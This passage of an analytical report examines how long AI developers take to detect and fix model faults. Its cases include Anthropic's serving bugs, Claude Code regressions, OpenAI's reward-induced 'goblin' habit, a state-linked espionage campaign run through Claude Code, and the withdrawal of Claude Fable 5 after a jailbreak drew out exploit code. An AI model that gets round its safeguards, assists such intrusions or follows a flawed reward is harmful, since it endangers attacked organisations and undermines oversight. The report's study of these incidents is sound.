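A prompt review would not have prevented the January episode, because xAI had deliberately released the editing feature and relaxed its rules on sexual material. Siddiqui and colleagues report that Musk was pressing staff to increase the time people spent with Grok. Worldwide downloads of the app were 72% higher in the first 19 days of January than in the same period in December, which gave xAI a commercial reason to keep the feature available.

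X's safety staff who saw the danger also found it hard to work out which team at xAI to contact. Three senior employees responsible for safety and model behaviour announced their departures in early December, weeks before the feature's launch. X has filed three annual reports under EU law on the risks of its service, and Vergnolle found that none assessed Grok.

Regulators have not yet ruled whether this broke the law. The European Commission's investigation was still open in December 2026. Ofcom, Britain's regulator, opened its own on 12 January and has since narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026).

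xAI advertised for more safety staff after the January scandal. Herald Business later reported that the safety team, which had about six members at the end of 2025, had become smaller.

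## Faults that went unrecognised for weeks

Anyone on X could see that Grok was praising Hitler, but a slight decline in the quality of a model's work is harder to notice because good models also make mistakes and some users always complain. Such declines have lasted for weeks in products from Anthropic and OpenAI.

Such a fault can stay in service through three successive delays: before anyone complains, before complaints convince staff that something is wrong, and before staff find the cause. The first two are part of the detection lag, and the third is part of decision time. Engineers can roll back a change without understanding why it caused harm, but they have to know which change to undo.

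### Three overlapping bugs in Claude, August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs in the systems that run its Claude models. Anthropic sells access to Claude directly and through the cloud services Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. It runs the models on three kinds of chip, each needing its own software adjustments.

The routing error began on 5 August, when some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers meant for a forthcoming version that could take in much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine load-balancing change sent more of them to the wrong servers. The share reached 16% in the worst hour of 31 August.

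About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. A small error rate can affect that many people because they use the service repeatedly. If each conversation had a 0.8% chance of going wrong, someone who started 45 conversations would have a 30% chance of at least one bad one. If the chance were 16% per conversation, the risk would be about the same after only two. The routing was also "sticky", meaning that later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users could get many poor answers in a row while others noticed nothing.

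The second bug corrupted the models' output. On 25 August Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to its servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The models then occasionally gave a high probability to text that should almost never appear, such as a Thai greeting in the middle of an English answer or an obvious syntax error in code.

The third bug affected how Claude chooses each token (a word or piece of a word). The model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random from the most likely. In December 2024, engineers found that the most likely token sometimes vanished from the choices, and they added a workaround. In late August 2025, they fixed what they thought was the cause, a mismatch between calculations at 16-bit and 32-bit precision, and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper fault. The software used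 a faster, approximate method to find the most likely tokens, and under some conditions this method returned completely wrong results.

| | Routing error | Corrupted output | Token-selection error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onset | 5 August | 25 August | 25 or 26 August |
| Models | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 |
| Share of requests | 0.8%, later up to 16%; at most 0.18% on Bedrock; under 0.0004% on Vertex AI | Not published | Not published |
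| Recognised | Between late August and 4 September | By 2 September | By 4 September for Haiku 3.5, by 12 September for Opus 3 |
| Correction | Fix on 4 September | Rollback on 2 September | Rollback on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 |
| Completion | Anthropic's own services and Vertex AI by 16 September, Bedrock by 18 September | Opus models by 28 August, Sonnet 4 on 2 September | With each rollback |

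The corrupted output and the token-selection error did not affect the two cloud services. Anthropic dates the last repair on Bedrock to 18 September, a day after it published the post-mortem, so it must either have predicted that date or added it later.

### Why Anthropic was slow to accept the complaints

Users began reporting worse answers in early August, soon after the routing error began, but staff could not tell these reports from the usual variation in feedback. They started investigating only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Doubt about the reports therefore accounts for about three weeks of the delay. Finding the cause and preparing a fix took about another week.

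Anthropic normally checks each change by running benchmarks and safety tests, having engineers try it out by hand, and releasing it to a small canary group first. It admits that the tests it ran did not capture the problems users were describing, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. A coding agent that writes a faulty line may notice the error, correct it and pass the test, but its user would still see a slower and clumsier session.

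Anthropic's privacy rules also kept engineers from reading the faulty conversations they needed to reproduce the bugs. The rules protect users by limiting when staff may open their exchanges with Claude, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback.

All three bugs were active between about 26 August and 2 September, and each produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. As a result, users' reports contradicted one another and together looked like random deterioration with no single cause. Complaints jumped on 29 August, the day of the load-balancing change, but staff did not immediately connect the two. They had no clear way to match complaints to recent changes, and a change in load balancing does not normally affect the quality of answers.

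The token-selection error was also hard to diagnose once staff were looking for it. The same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next, depending on which operations ran just before or after and whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools. They could not reproduce the bug in Sonnet 4 but rolled that model back as a precaution. This was sensible, since waiting for proof would have exposed users to the bug for longer if the model had it.

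Anthropic later replaced the approximate method with an exact one, accepting a slight loss of efficiency. It also promised more sensitive tests, continuous quality tests on the live service, and better tools for investigating feedback without weakening privacy.

### Notices that declared the bugs resolved

Anthropic's public notices from the time give shorter durations than the post-mortem. *Model output quality* (2025), a page of dated updates, announced on 9 September that two bugs were "resolved" and dated the routing error from 5 August to 4 September, or 30 days. According to the post-mortem, the fix did not reach all of Anthropic's own services until 16 September, 42 days after the error began. Perhaps only a few requests were still being misrouted after 4 September, but neither account gives a figure for those days.

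The notice also gave a premature end date, 5 September, for the token-selection error. On 12 September Anthropic added that the bug had also affected Opus 3, which it rolled back the same day after finding user reports consistent with the bug. Opus 3 users may have had the fault for three days after Anthropic announced it was resolved.

*Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) mentions an earlier notice reporting that a fault had affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours. That fits the dates of the corrupted output in those models, 25 to 28 August. If this was the same bug, Sonnet 4 users kept getting corrupted answers for five more days. A developer can truthfully announce that a fault has ended in one model while the same fault continues in another.

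### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Seven months later Anthropic published a second such account, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traces complaints about Claude Code to three changes in the software around the model. The changes also affected two related products but not the API.

| Change | Onset | Correction | Exposure time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March | 7 April | 34 days |
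| Repeated deletion of earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | 15 days |
| Instruction to write shorter messages | 16 April | 20 April | 4 days |

For the first change, Anthropic deliberately lowered Claude's default amount of reasoning because long reasoning sometimes made Claude Code seem frozen, and it told users why. Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find and change, but most users kept the default. The company knew what it had changed and didn't have to search for a cause, but it took most of the 34 days to accept that its choice was a mistake.

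The deletion of earlier reasoning was a programming error. Claude Code normally keeps a record of the model's reasoning so that Claude can see why it took earlier steps. Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, to make resuming cheaper. Instead, the program cleared it at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working with less and less record of its reasons, and users noticed repetition and odd choices of tools.

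This error got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One ran only inside the company, and the other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which happened to suppress the bug in most sessions. Staff needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, so diagnosis took about half or more of the time users were exposed to the error.

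Changes that the company had already announced may have distracted attention from the undiscovered fault. According to Fortune (2026), executives at first attributed the complaints to these changes, which were meant to reduce waiting times and token use. That explanation was partly right, since less reasoning did make answers worse, but it could not account for Claude's forgetfulness.

The date of a public outcry is a poor guide to when a subtle fault was active. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported users' complaints on 14 April, after Anthropic had corrected the first two faults and two days before it introduced the third. A reporter who tested an up-to-date copy of Claude Code that day would have found none of the three.

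Some users investigated the faults themselves. ice-ice-bear (2026), a personal blog, cites Stella Laurenzo's analysis of 6,852 session files and 234,000 tool calls (actions an agent takes with other programs). It credits such outside audits with pushing Anthropic to act. Users have an advantage in this work because they can study their own sessions freely, while engineers need permission to read them. Anthropic also thanked the people who had posted specific, reproducible examples.

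Staff found the third fault themselves. The new model, Opus 4.7, was talkative, so they had added an instruction to its prompt limiting it to 25 words between tool calls and usually 100 in its final answer. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, engineers removed the prompt's lines one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed that the instruction lowered performance by 3%. They removed it in the next release. The fault lasted four days. It would probably have lasted longer if earlier complaints had not already led to an investigation, especially as users could easily have blamed the new model, which launched on the same day as the instruction.

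Estimates of the episode's length vary. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) gives six weeks in its title, while Willison's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) refers to two months of complaints. The changes span 47 days, from 4 March to 20 April, including a six-day gap when none was in force.

The improvements that Anthropic promised in 2025 may have helped a little, since the company says it could immediately confirm that the API and the systems running the models were unaffected. But its tests again failed to reproduce users' problems at first, because the faults were in another layer. Anthropic has since promised to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt more widely, to have more employees use the public version, and to introduce risky changes gradually.

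### Complaints about OpenAI's Codex

OpenAI had investigated similar complaints about its own coding agent, Codex, six months earlier and found no main cause. Users said that Codex had become worse around the launch of a new model, GPT-5-Codex, on 15 September 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that neither the team's own use of Codex nor its main product statistics showed a problem. The team still assigned some of its best engineers to look for one, and announced its plan on 24 October, 39 days after the launch.

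The engineers improved the feedback tool so they could trace a bad conversation to the exact hardware that produced it. They sorted through more than 100 reports a day and moved all OpenAI employees to the public version of Codex. They also built statistical models to see whether users were more likely to leave after being served by particular hardware or software versions.

After a week, the OpenAI team had found several small faults. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and OpenAI removed it. Codex also lost accuracy when it repeatedly summarised a long conversation to make room for more text, which was happening more often as people used it. Another bug made the model switch languages in the middle of an answer, much as Claude had, but it affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The team concluded that these faults, together with gradual changes in how people used Codex, explained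 the complaints better than any single large fault.

That conclusion shows why doubting complaints is sometimes reasonable. Users were right that some sessions had become worse, but part of the change probably came from more frequent summarising and more complicated set-ups, which rolling back to an earlier model would not have fixed.

OpenAI's search also missed a fault that johnzfitch describes in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*. OpenAI had introduced it in a version of Codex released on 1 October 2025, through a security measure that ran every time the program started. The team's report of 31 October does not mention it. On 8 January 2026 johnzfitch reported the fault to OpenAI with its cause, a way to reproduce it and measurements. OpenAI fixed it the next day, 100 days after the release. OpenAI had received general complaints for months, but it could act on this report at once because someone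 outside the company had already diagnosed the fault.

### Goblins in OpenAI's models

OpenAI measured its models' growing tendency to mention goblins soon after it appeared, but took about four months to find the cause. In November 2025, users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, and staff looked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to count those too. After the count, OpenAI accepted that the habit was real but judged it unimportant.

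In the second investigation, in March 2026, staff found that the "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. On average, Nerdy answers therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as answers in other styles.

This led staff to the reward that OpenAI had used to train the personality. In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, the reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without those words. The habit then spread to answers given without the Nerdy instructions, where it grew during training by nearly the same proportion as it did with them. OpenAI thinks that training the model on its own answers may have strengthened the habit further.

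OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March, removed the reward and filtered mentions of the creatures out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before staff found the cause. It mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had a Nerdy personality. Employees noticed this as soon as they tested the model in Codex, and they added an instruction to suppress these mentions.

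The delay mattered because OpenAI was training the next model in the meantime. A rollback would have returned users to an older model but left the faulty reward in place for future ones. The goblin habit was mostly harmless, so it is understandable that OpenAI did not hurry, but a dangerous habit that was equally subtle could spread to a successor in the same way.

### An espionage campaign run through Claude Code

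User reports may not reveal misuse of a model that is working as designed, because the customers misusing it have no reason to complain and their victims may not know they are under attack. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign in which attackers had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations. It attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

Anthropic's Logan Graham told Congress in December that the company had detected the campaign within two weeks of the attackers' first confirmed offensive activity. The printed transcript, House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), punctuates this statement as two sentences, but SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, reports it in the same sense. Detection may have taken longer if the attackers began earlier than Anthropic could confirm. They had posed as employees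 of legitimate security firms, and Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says that their sustained activity eventually triggered detection.

Anthropic began investigating immediately. Over the next ten days it banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations where appropriate and worked with the authorities. Some bans may have come much earlier than others, but Anthropic has not published the date of each one. If the investigation ended with the last ban, the attackers had access to at least one account for up to about 24 days after their first confirmed attack. Anthropic disclosed the campaign on 13 November, about two months after detecting it.

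## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, timed from outside

Fear of cyberattacks also led to the withdrawal of Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the company to restrict access to the model, and Anthropic switched it off for everyone that evening. Anthropic published the minute the order arrived, and a programmer outside the company recorded the minute he lost access. None of the earlier cases has both times, so this is the most precisely timed withdrawal so far.

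Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the general public on Tuesday 9 June. It released Claude Mythos 5 at the same time, which uses the same underlying model but has fewer safeguards. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, so it limited access to a small group of partners for defensive work.

### From Amazon's report to a written order

Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and one of the cloud companies that sell its models. Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak of Fable 5 within two days of the launch. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Axios' *How Amazon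 and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* adds that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

The government issued its order about a day after Jassy's call. It may have partly prepared the order before the call, since the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a *Washington Post* report that Herrera and Nolan cite.

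Accounts of that Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and provided no details of the threat. The models were still running when that deadline passed at 2:30 p.m. The written order from the Commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The two sources may be describing the same conversations, since several hours of talks would fit between the call and the order, but "early" suggests that the official meant the morning.

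It is less clear when Anthropic first knew of the jailbreak. Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the date Amazon contacted the company was unknown. If Amazon contacted it between the launch and Jassy's call, Anthropic had known for about one day to a little over three days when it withdrew the model.

### A script that asked once a minute

Simon Willison was still using Fable 5 in Claude's web app and in Claude Code at 9:01 p.m. Eastern. He also ran a script that sent "hi" to the model through Anthropic's API and waited a minute after each answer before trying again. He published the end of the log in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026). Attempt 36 got a reply at 9:57:59 p.m., and attempt 37 failed at 9:59:00 p.m., 4 hours and 38 minutes after the order.

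The change therefore reached his account within a window of about a minute, whereas news reports said only that users had lost access by about 10 p.m. The error was also clearly deliberate. It had the code 404, the standard web code for "not found", and its message recommended Claude Opus 4.8 and linked to Anthropic's statement.

Willison tested one account through one interface. Other customers may have lost access earlier or later, and the apps may have followed a different schedule. The published log also ends at the first refusal, so it doesn't show whether a request a few seconds later would have reached a server that was still answering.

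Anthropic posted a status notice at 8:50 p.m. Eastern, 69 minutes before Willison lost access. IsDown, a website that copies such notices from many companies, reproduces it in *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). Timing the withdrawal by that notice alone would give 3 hours and 29 minutes, a quarter less than the time it took for Willison's account to lose access. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, announced at 9:26 p.m. that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026).

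| Eastern time, 12 June | Event | Time since the written order |
|---|---|---|
| 1:00 p.m. | Government demands withdrawal within 90 minutes, according to a source at Anthropic | −4 h 21 min |
| 5:21 p.m. | Written order arrives | 0 |
| 8:50 p.m. | Anthropic's status page announces the suspension | 3 h 29 min |
| 9:01 p.m. | Willison can still use Fable 5 in two Anthropic products | 3 h 40 min |
| 9:26 p.m. | AWS announces that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access | 4 h 05 min |
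| 9:57 p.m. | Willison's last successful API request | 4 h 36 min |
| 9:59 p.m. | First refusal | 4 h 38 min |

Time zones can still cause errors in a timeline this exact. A monthly list from IsDown (2026) dates Anthropic's notice to 12 June at 00:50 UTC, which would be more than 20 hours before the order arrived. The site apparently combined the US date with the UTC time.

### Where the 4 hours and 38 minutes went

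The interval includes some of the time Anthropic took to decide, as well as the time it took to carry out the withdrawal, because the government's order did not itself instruct the company's engineers. Anthropic had evidently decided to comply by 8:50 p.m., so withdrawing the model from Willison's account took at least 69 minutes. It took at most 4 hours and 38 minutes, unless staff had begun before the written order came.

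Only one public account covers the company's part of the interval. A US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, received the letter, realised that it effectively meant taking the models offline, and called Lutnick back. Lutnick replied that this was the goal. Some of the delay was therefore spent establishing what the order required. The official did not give the time of the call.

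Rejecting requests at the gateway should take minutes, so the technical change was probably a small part of the total time. Engineers may also have had to test the rule, write the new error message and coordinate with the cloud companies. Managers could have chosen to wait so that customers had some warning. Anthropic has not published a breakdown, and an outside script can't provide one.

The starting point affects the measured time more than the precision of the script does. The withdrawal took 8 hours and 59 minutes from the 1 p.m. call. An official who considers the telephone demand binding would call that slow, while Anthropic can point out that it had no written order until 5:21 p.m.

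### Why an order about foreign nationals cut off everyone

The order barred foreign nationals from the two models, whether abroad or in the United States, and made no exception for Anthropic's employees. It did not mention American users. Under US export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country counts as exporting it, which lawyers call a "deemed export". Herrera and Nolan report that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties.

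Anthropic could not apply that distinction. The order took effect immediately, and a user's internet address shows roughly where they are, not their citizenship. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. Blocking foreign addresses would have been quick but would have left the models open to foreign nationals living in the United States.

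Anthropic could control access more easily for organisations it knew. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that some weeks earlier the company had quickly cut off one telecommunications firm's access to Mythos at the government's request. On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, four days before it lifted the controls on Fable 5. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but Anthropic knew who its customers were.

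The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they now need ways to check users' nationality. Such checks have to exist before an order comes, because collecting and verifying documents from millions of people would have taken much longer than switching the model off. If the official's account of the call is right, though, a more selective shutdown would not have satisfied Lutnick.

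### Open sessions, other companies' products and the substitute model

Willison's script measured when new requests began to fail. Customers with open conversations would have received the same error on their next message once the block reached them. The notices from that night don't mention answers already in progress. The API's automatic switch to a substitute model probably didn't help, because it is triggered by a classifier's refusal and Willison received a "not found" error.

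Companies that had built Fable 5 into their own products handled its withdrawal separately. GitHub suspended the model in every version of its coding assistant, Copilot, on 12 June and left the other Claude models available (GitHub, 2026). Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, reported at 11:04 p.m. Eastern that it had disabled Fable 5. According to Pingoru's *Notion incident* (2026), custom agents that customers had set to use Fable 5 would run on Opus 4.8 instead.

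Netlify, which hosts websites, was slower to tell its customers. It posted a notice at 4:25 a.m. Eastern the next day, when requests to Fable 5 through its gateway were already failing. Pingoru's *Netlify incident* (2026) lists the incident as lasting two days and one hour because Netlify marked it resolved on 15 June, but the model stayed off for another two weeks.

When so many users lose a model at once, they may overload the one they are told to use instead. Four minutes after Willison's first refusal, Anthropic began investigating errors on Opus 4.8, which it reported resolved at 10:11 p.m. (IsDown's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.8* (2026)). Anthropic did not publish a cause. IsDown lists ten other incidents naming Opus 4.8 between 29 May and 16 June, or about one every two days, so the chance of an unrelated incident beginning in any given hour is roughly 2%. A link to the shutdown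 is therefore likely but unproven, particularly since other customers may have lost Fable 5 at other times.

### A dismissed warning or a minor finding

David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote on X that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, and that Amodei refused when officials asked him to fix it or withdraw the model. The administration then issued the order reluctantly. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) also cites officials who called the controls a last resort. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access.

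Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow, that the government had described it only verbally, and that other public models could do the same things without a jailbreak. It objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over such a finding, and argued that applying that standard to every developer would essentially stop new releases.

Anthropic seems to have become slightly less certain about what the government had seen. In the copy of its statement that Willison quoted that night, Anthropic wrote that it had reviewed "the report", but the later version has "a report that we believe is the basis" of the order. Anthropic may have been arguing about a document without being sure that officials were relying on it.

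Tests done during the suspension support Anthropic's account of what the jailbreak had produced. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic reported on 30 June that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration.

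Several outside experts agreed. Anthropic gave Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, and she told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. Anthropic had chosen her, so her opinion is not wholly independent. But Kahn reported that by 15 June about 100 security professionals had signed an open letter asking the government to rescind the controls. They argued that other models were also good at finding and exploiting flaws, and that taking the best tools away from defenders was dangerous.

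Officials were worried about more than the examples in Amazon's report. One told Axios that the government did not regard other companies' models as national security threats because none exceeded the level of Mythos. On this view, any way around Fable 5's safeguards was worrying because they restricted access to a stronger model, even if the first people to get around them had found nothing new. Addressing that concern required finding out how much more of Mythos's ability the same jailbreak could reach, which tests of other models could not show. After two weeks of review, Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos.

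Nolan also mentions an allegation from Semafor's unnamed sources that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish what evidence there was for this, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised the suspicion with the company. Active use by attackers would have been a much stronger reason to act quickly than a laboratory finding.

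Anthropic seems to have a better case on the severity of the jailbreak than on the speed of its response. It knew of the jailbreak before the order, and neither side's account suggests that it had put a mitigation in place by Friday afternoon. It already had classifiers that it could have made stricter, which would have blocked more harmless requests but might have given Lutnick the fix that officials said they wanted. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky" legal ground, partly because users reach the model through a service and never receive a copy.

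### Eighteen days until the return

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but talks had stalled by Tuesday. A US official told Axios that Anthropic wanted to show it had already resolved the problem and was only fine-tuning. The NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, judged the changes insufficient and asked for more. Agency heads then approved the revised safeguards one by one.

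The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to its own apps and API on 1 July. Headlines differ on how long the suspension lasted. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, gives two weeks, Axios reports a 20-day showdown, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* gives three weeks. A little over 18 days passed between Willison's first refusal and the early hours of 1 July.

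Those 18 days include at least two rounds of repairs and the time agencies took to test and approve them. Anthropic has not published the date it finished the final version, so its engineering time is unknown. If it had the fix ready after a week, it spent most of the suspension waiting for approval.

Anthropic had promised to restore access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft "as quickly as possible" but had given no date. Access through Amazon had partly returned by 2:50 a.m. Eastern on 1 July (11:50 p.m. on 30 June in California), when the Japanese IT company Classmethod got an answer from Fable 5 on Amazon Bedrock. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) found that the route through US data centres worked, while a global route returned errors on every try. A second connection point returned an error indicating that the model did not exist, but Classmethod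 had not tested it in June, so Fable 5 may never have been available there.

Bedrock was therefore only partly back, and whether it worked for a customer depended on the route in their code. Services built on the model came back during the day. GitHub announced on 1 July that it had re-enabled the model in Copilot, in a post copied by TraeAI (2026), and Notion closed its incident at 6:08 p.m. Eastern.

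### The new classifier and its false alarms

Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with the model unchanged and a new classifier trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When it does, the user gets a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead. The company says that in the few cases that get through, the model may give some information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker.

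The figure applies to one known technique, and Anthropic did not publish the number of tests behind it. With a 99% block rate and independent attempts, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. But repeated attempts might fail for the same reason, and Anthropic also looks for patterns of misuse after the fact, so it could notice the user before an attempt succeeds.

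Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the weakness and that trying would only make the model worse for defenders. The block rate suggests she was too pessimistic about a fix. She was at least partly right about the effect on defenders, because the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

Some false alarms are intentional, because Anthropic sets its classifiers to block a band of probably harmless requests, which it calls a safety margin. The margin is meant to keep a jailbreak that gets slightly past the boundary from reaching anything dangerous. Anthropic had already made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days of the return, users were complaining about restrictions on coding and basic biology questions.

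Anthropic took about two months to announce a substantial reduction in interventions. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported on 1 September that medical and biology questions would trigger 85% fewer interventions, and that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. A developer can end a withdrawal sooner by accepting a crude filter, but its users then have to put up with the filter for longer than they went without the model.

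### A severity scale for jailbreaks

In June, Anthropic and the government had no common measure of how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic began to draft one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It had published an early version by 3 July, when *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reported on it. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (for information only) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

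Assessors score a jailbreak on four questions and add up the scores:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools already available
- how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on
- how little effort and skill it takes to turn into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could find or obtain it

If the first score is zero, the assessment stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise if, for example, no quick fix exists.

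Anthropic illustrates the first question with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw then would have been serious. The same finding today would score zero, because every security scanner can detect Log4Shell.

By this rule, the jailbreak that Amazon found would probably get CJS-0, because Anthropic found in tests that weaker models could already do what the jailbreak allowed. The scale therefore incorporates Anthropic's position in the June argument. An official who judges a jailbreak by the strength of the model behind the safeguards would have to persuade the assessors that Amazon's gave attackers something new.

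While Fable 5 was still offline, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had proposed a different test in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026). It scores a jailbreak by how many kinds of request it works on, whether it survives long conversations and agents' tasks, how dangerous the resulting content is, and how many people could reproduce it. Like the other test, it gives little weight to capabilities that are already available. The larger difference is that CNAS wants the government to do the scoring. CAISI and the NSA would receive reports, reproduce the jailbreak and try it on other companies' models, and the government would match its response to the result. Responses would range from a patch to verified identity checks and, for the worst cases, cutting off public access.

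Anthropic has promised to begin deploying preliminary mitigations for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity. It is also setting up a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. That should speed up detection, but the promise sets no limit on how long scoring the severity may take. In June the two sides were still disputing the severity when the model went offline.

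## What outage records and incident databases show

The cases of Tay, GPT-4o, Grok and Claude are too few and too different to average. AI companies' status pages list hundreds of outages, and public databases list thousands of incidents in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. But neither kind of record was designed to measure how quickly developers respond to a model's bad behaviour.

### How long outages last

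During an outage, a company usually posts notices on a public status page. Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, collected every notice that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chatbot company Character.AI had published by 31 August 2024. A full set of notices has four stages: "investigating", "identified" (staff know the cause), "monitoring" (a fix is in place) and "resolved". Chu and colleagues define recovery time as the time from "investigating" to "resolved", or from the earliest stage posted if the company skipped "investigating".

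| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Character.AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | 365 | 141 | 36 |
| Resolved within 30 minutes | 20% | 37% | 23% |
| Resolved within 3 hours | 74% | 83% | 69% |
| Lasted more than a day | 6% | 8% | 6% |
| Chatbot, median recovery | 1.32 hours | 0.93 hours | 1.00 hours |
| Chatbot, mean recovery | 3.64 hours | 3.16 hours | 3.95 hours |
| API, median recovery | 1.23 hours | 0.77 hours | – |
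| API, mean recovery | 2.56 hours | 2.81 hours | – |

The means are two to four times the medians because a few outages last very long. Chu and colleagues conclude from the medians that OpenAI's API recovers more slowly than Anthropic's, but OpenAI's mean recovery time is slightly shorter.

Official recovery times can leave out the start of an outage. In a ChatGPT outage on 10 April 2024, user complaints on the website Downdetector rose to an abnormal level around 17:30, and OpenAI began investigating at 17:56. Staff took 2 hours and 43 minutes to find the cause, 10 minutes to put a fix in place and 7 minutes to confirm that it worked. The official recovery time of three hours leaves out about the first 26 minutes.

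Recorded recovery times can also include time after the service has recovered. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.5* (2026) records an outage that the company first posted at 11:30 UTC on 28 January. The service had fully recovered by 11:50, but staff marked the incident resolved only at 12:30, so its recovery time by this definition is an hour instead of 20 minutes. In the data Chu and colleagues collected, the checking stage took between 44% and 83% of the recovery time, depending on the service. They take this as a sign that companies are slow to deploy fixes, but staff probably spend some of that time watching a service that already works, as a precaution.

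Microsoft's internal records show much longer times. Ranganathan and colleagues found that a quarter of severe incidents took more than about 32 hours to mitigate in April 2025 and more than about 49 hours in May. They measure from onset, which lengthens the times a little. A bigger reason for the difference may be that about 96% of their incidents affected a single endpoint, the address at which customers reach one model, and a company might never post such a local fault on its public page.

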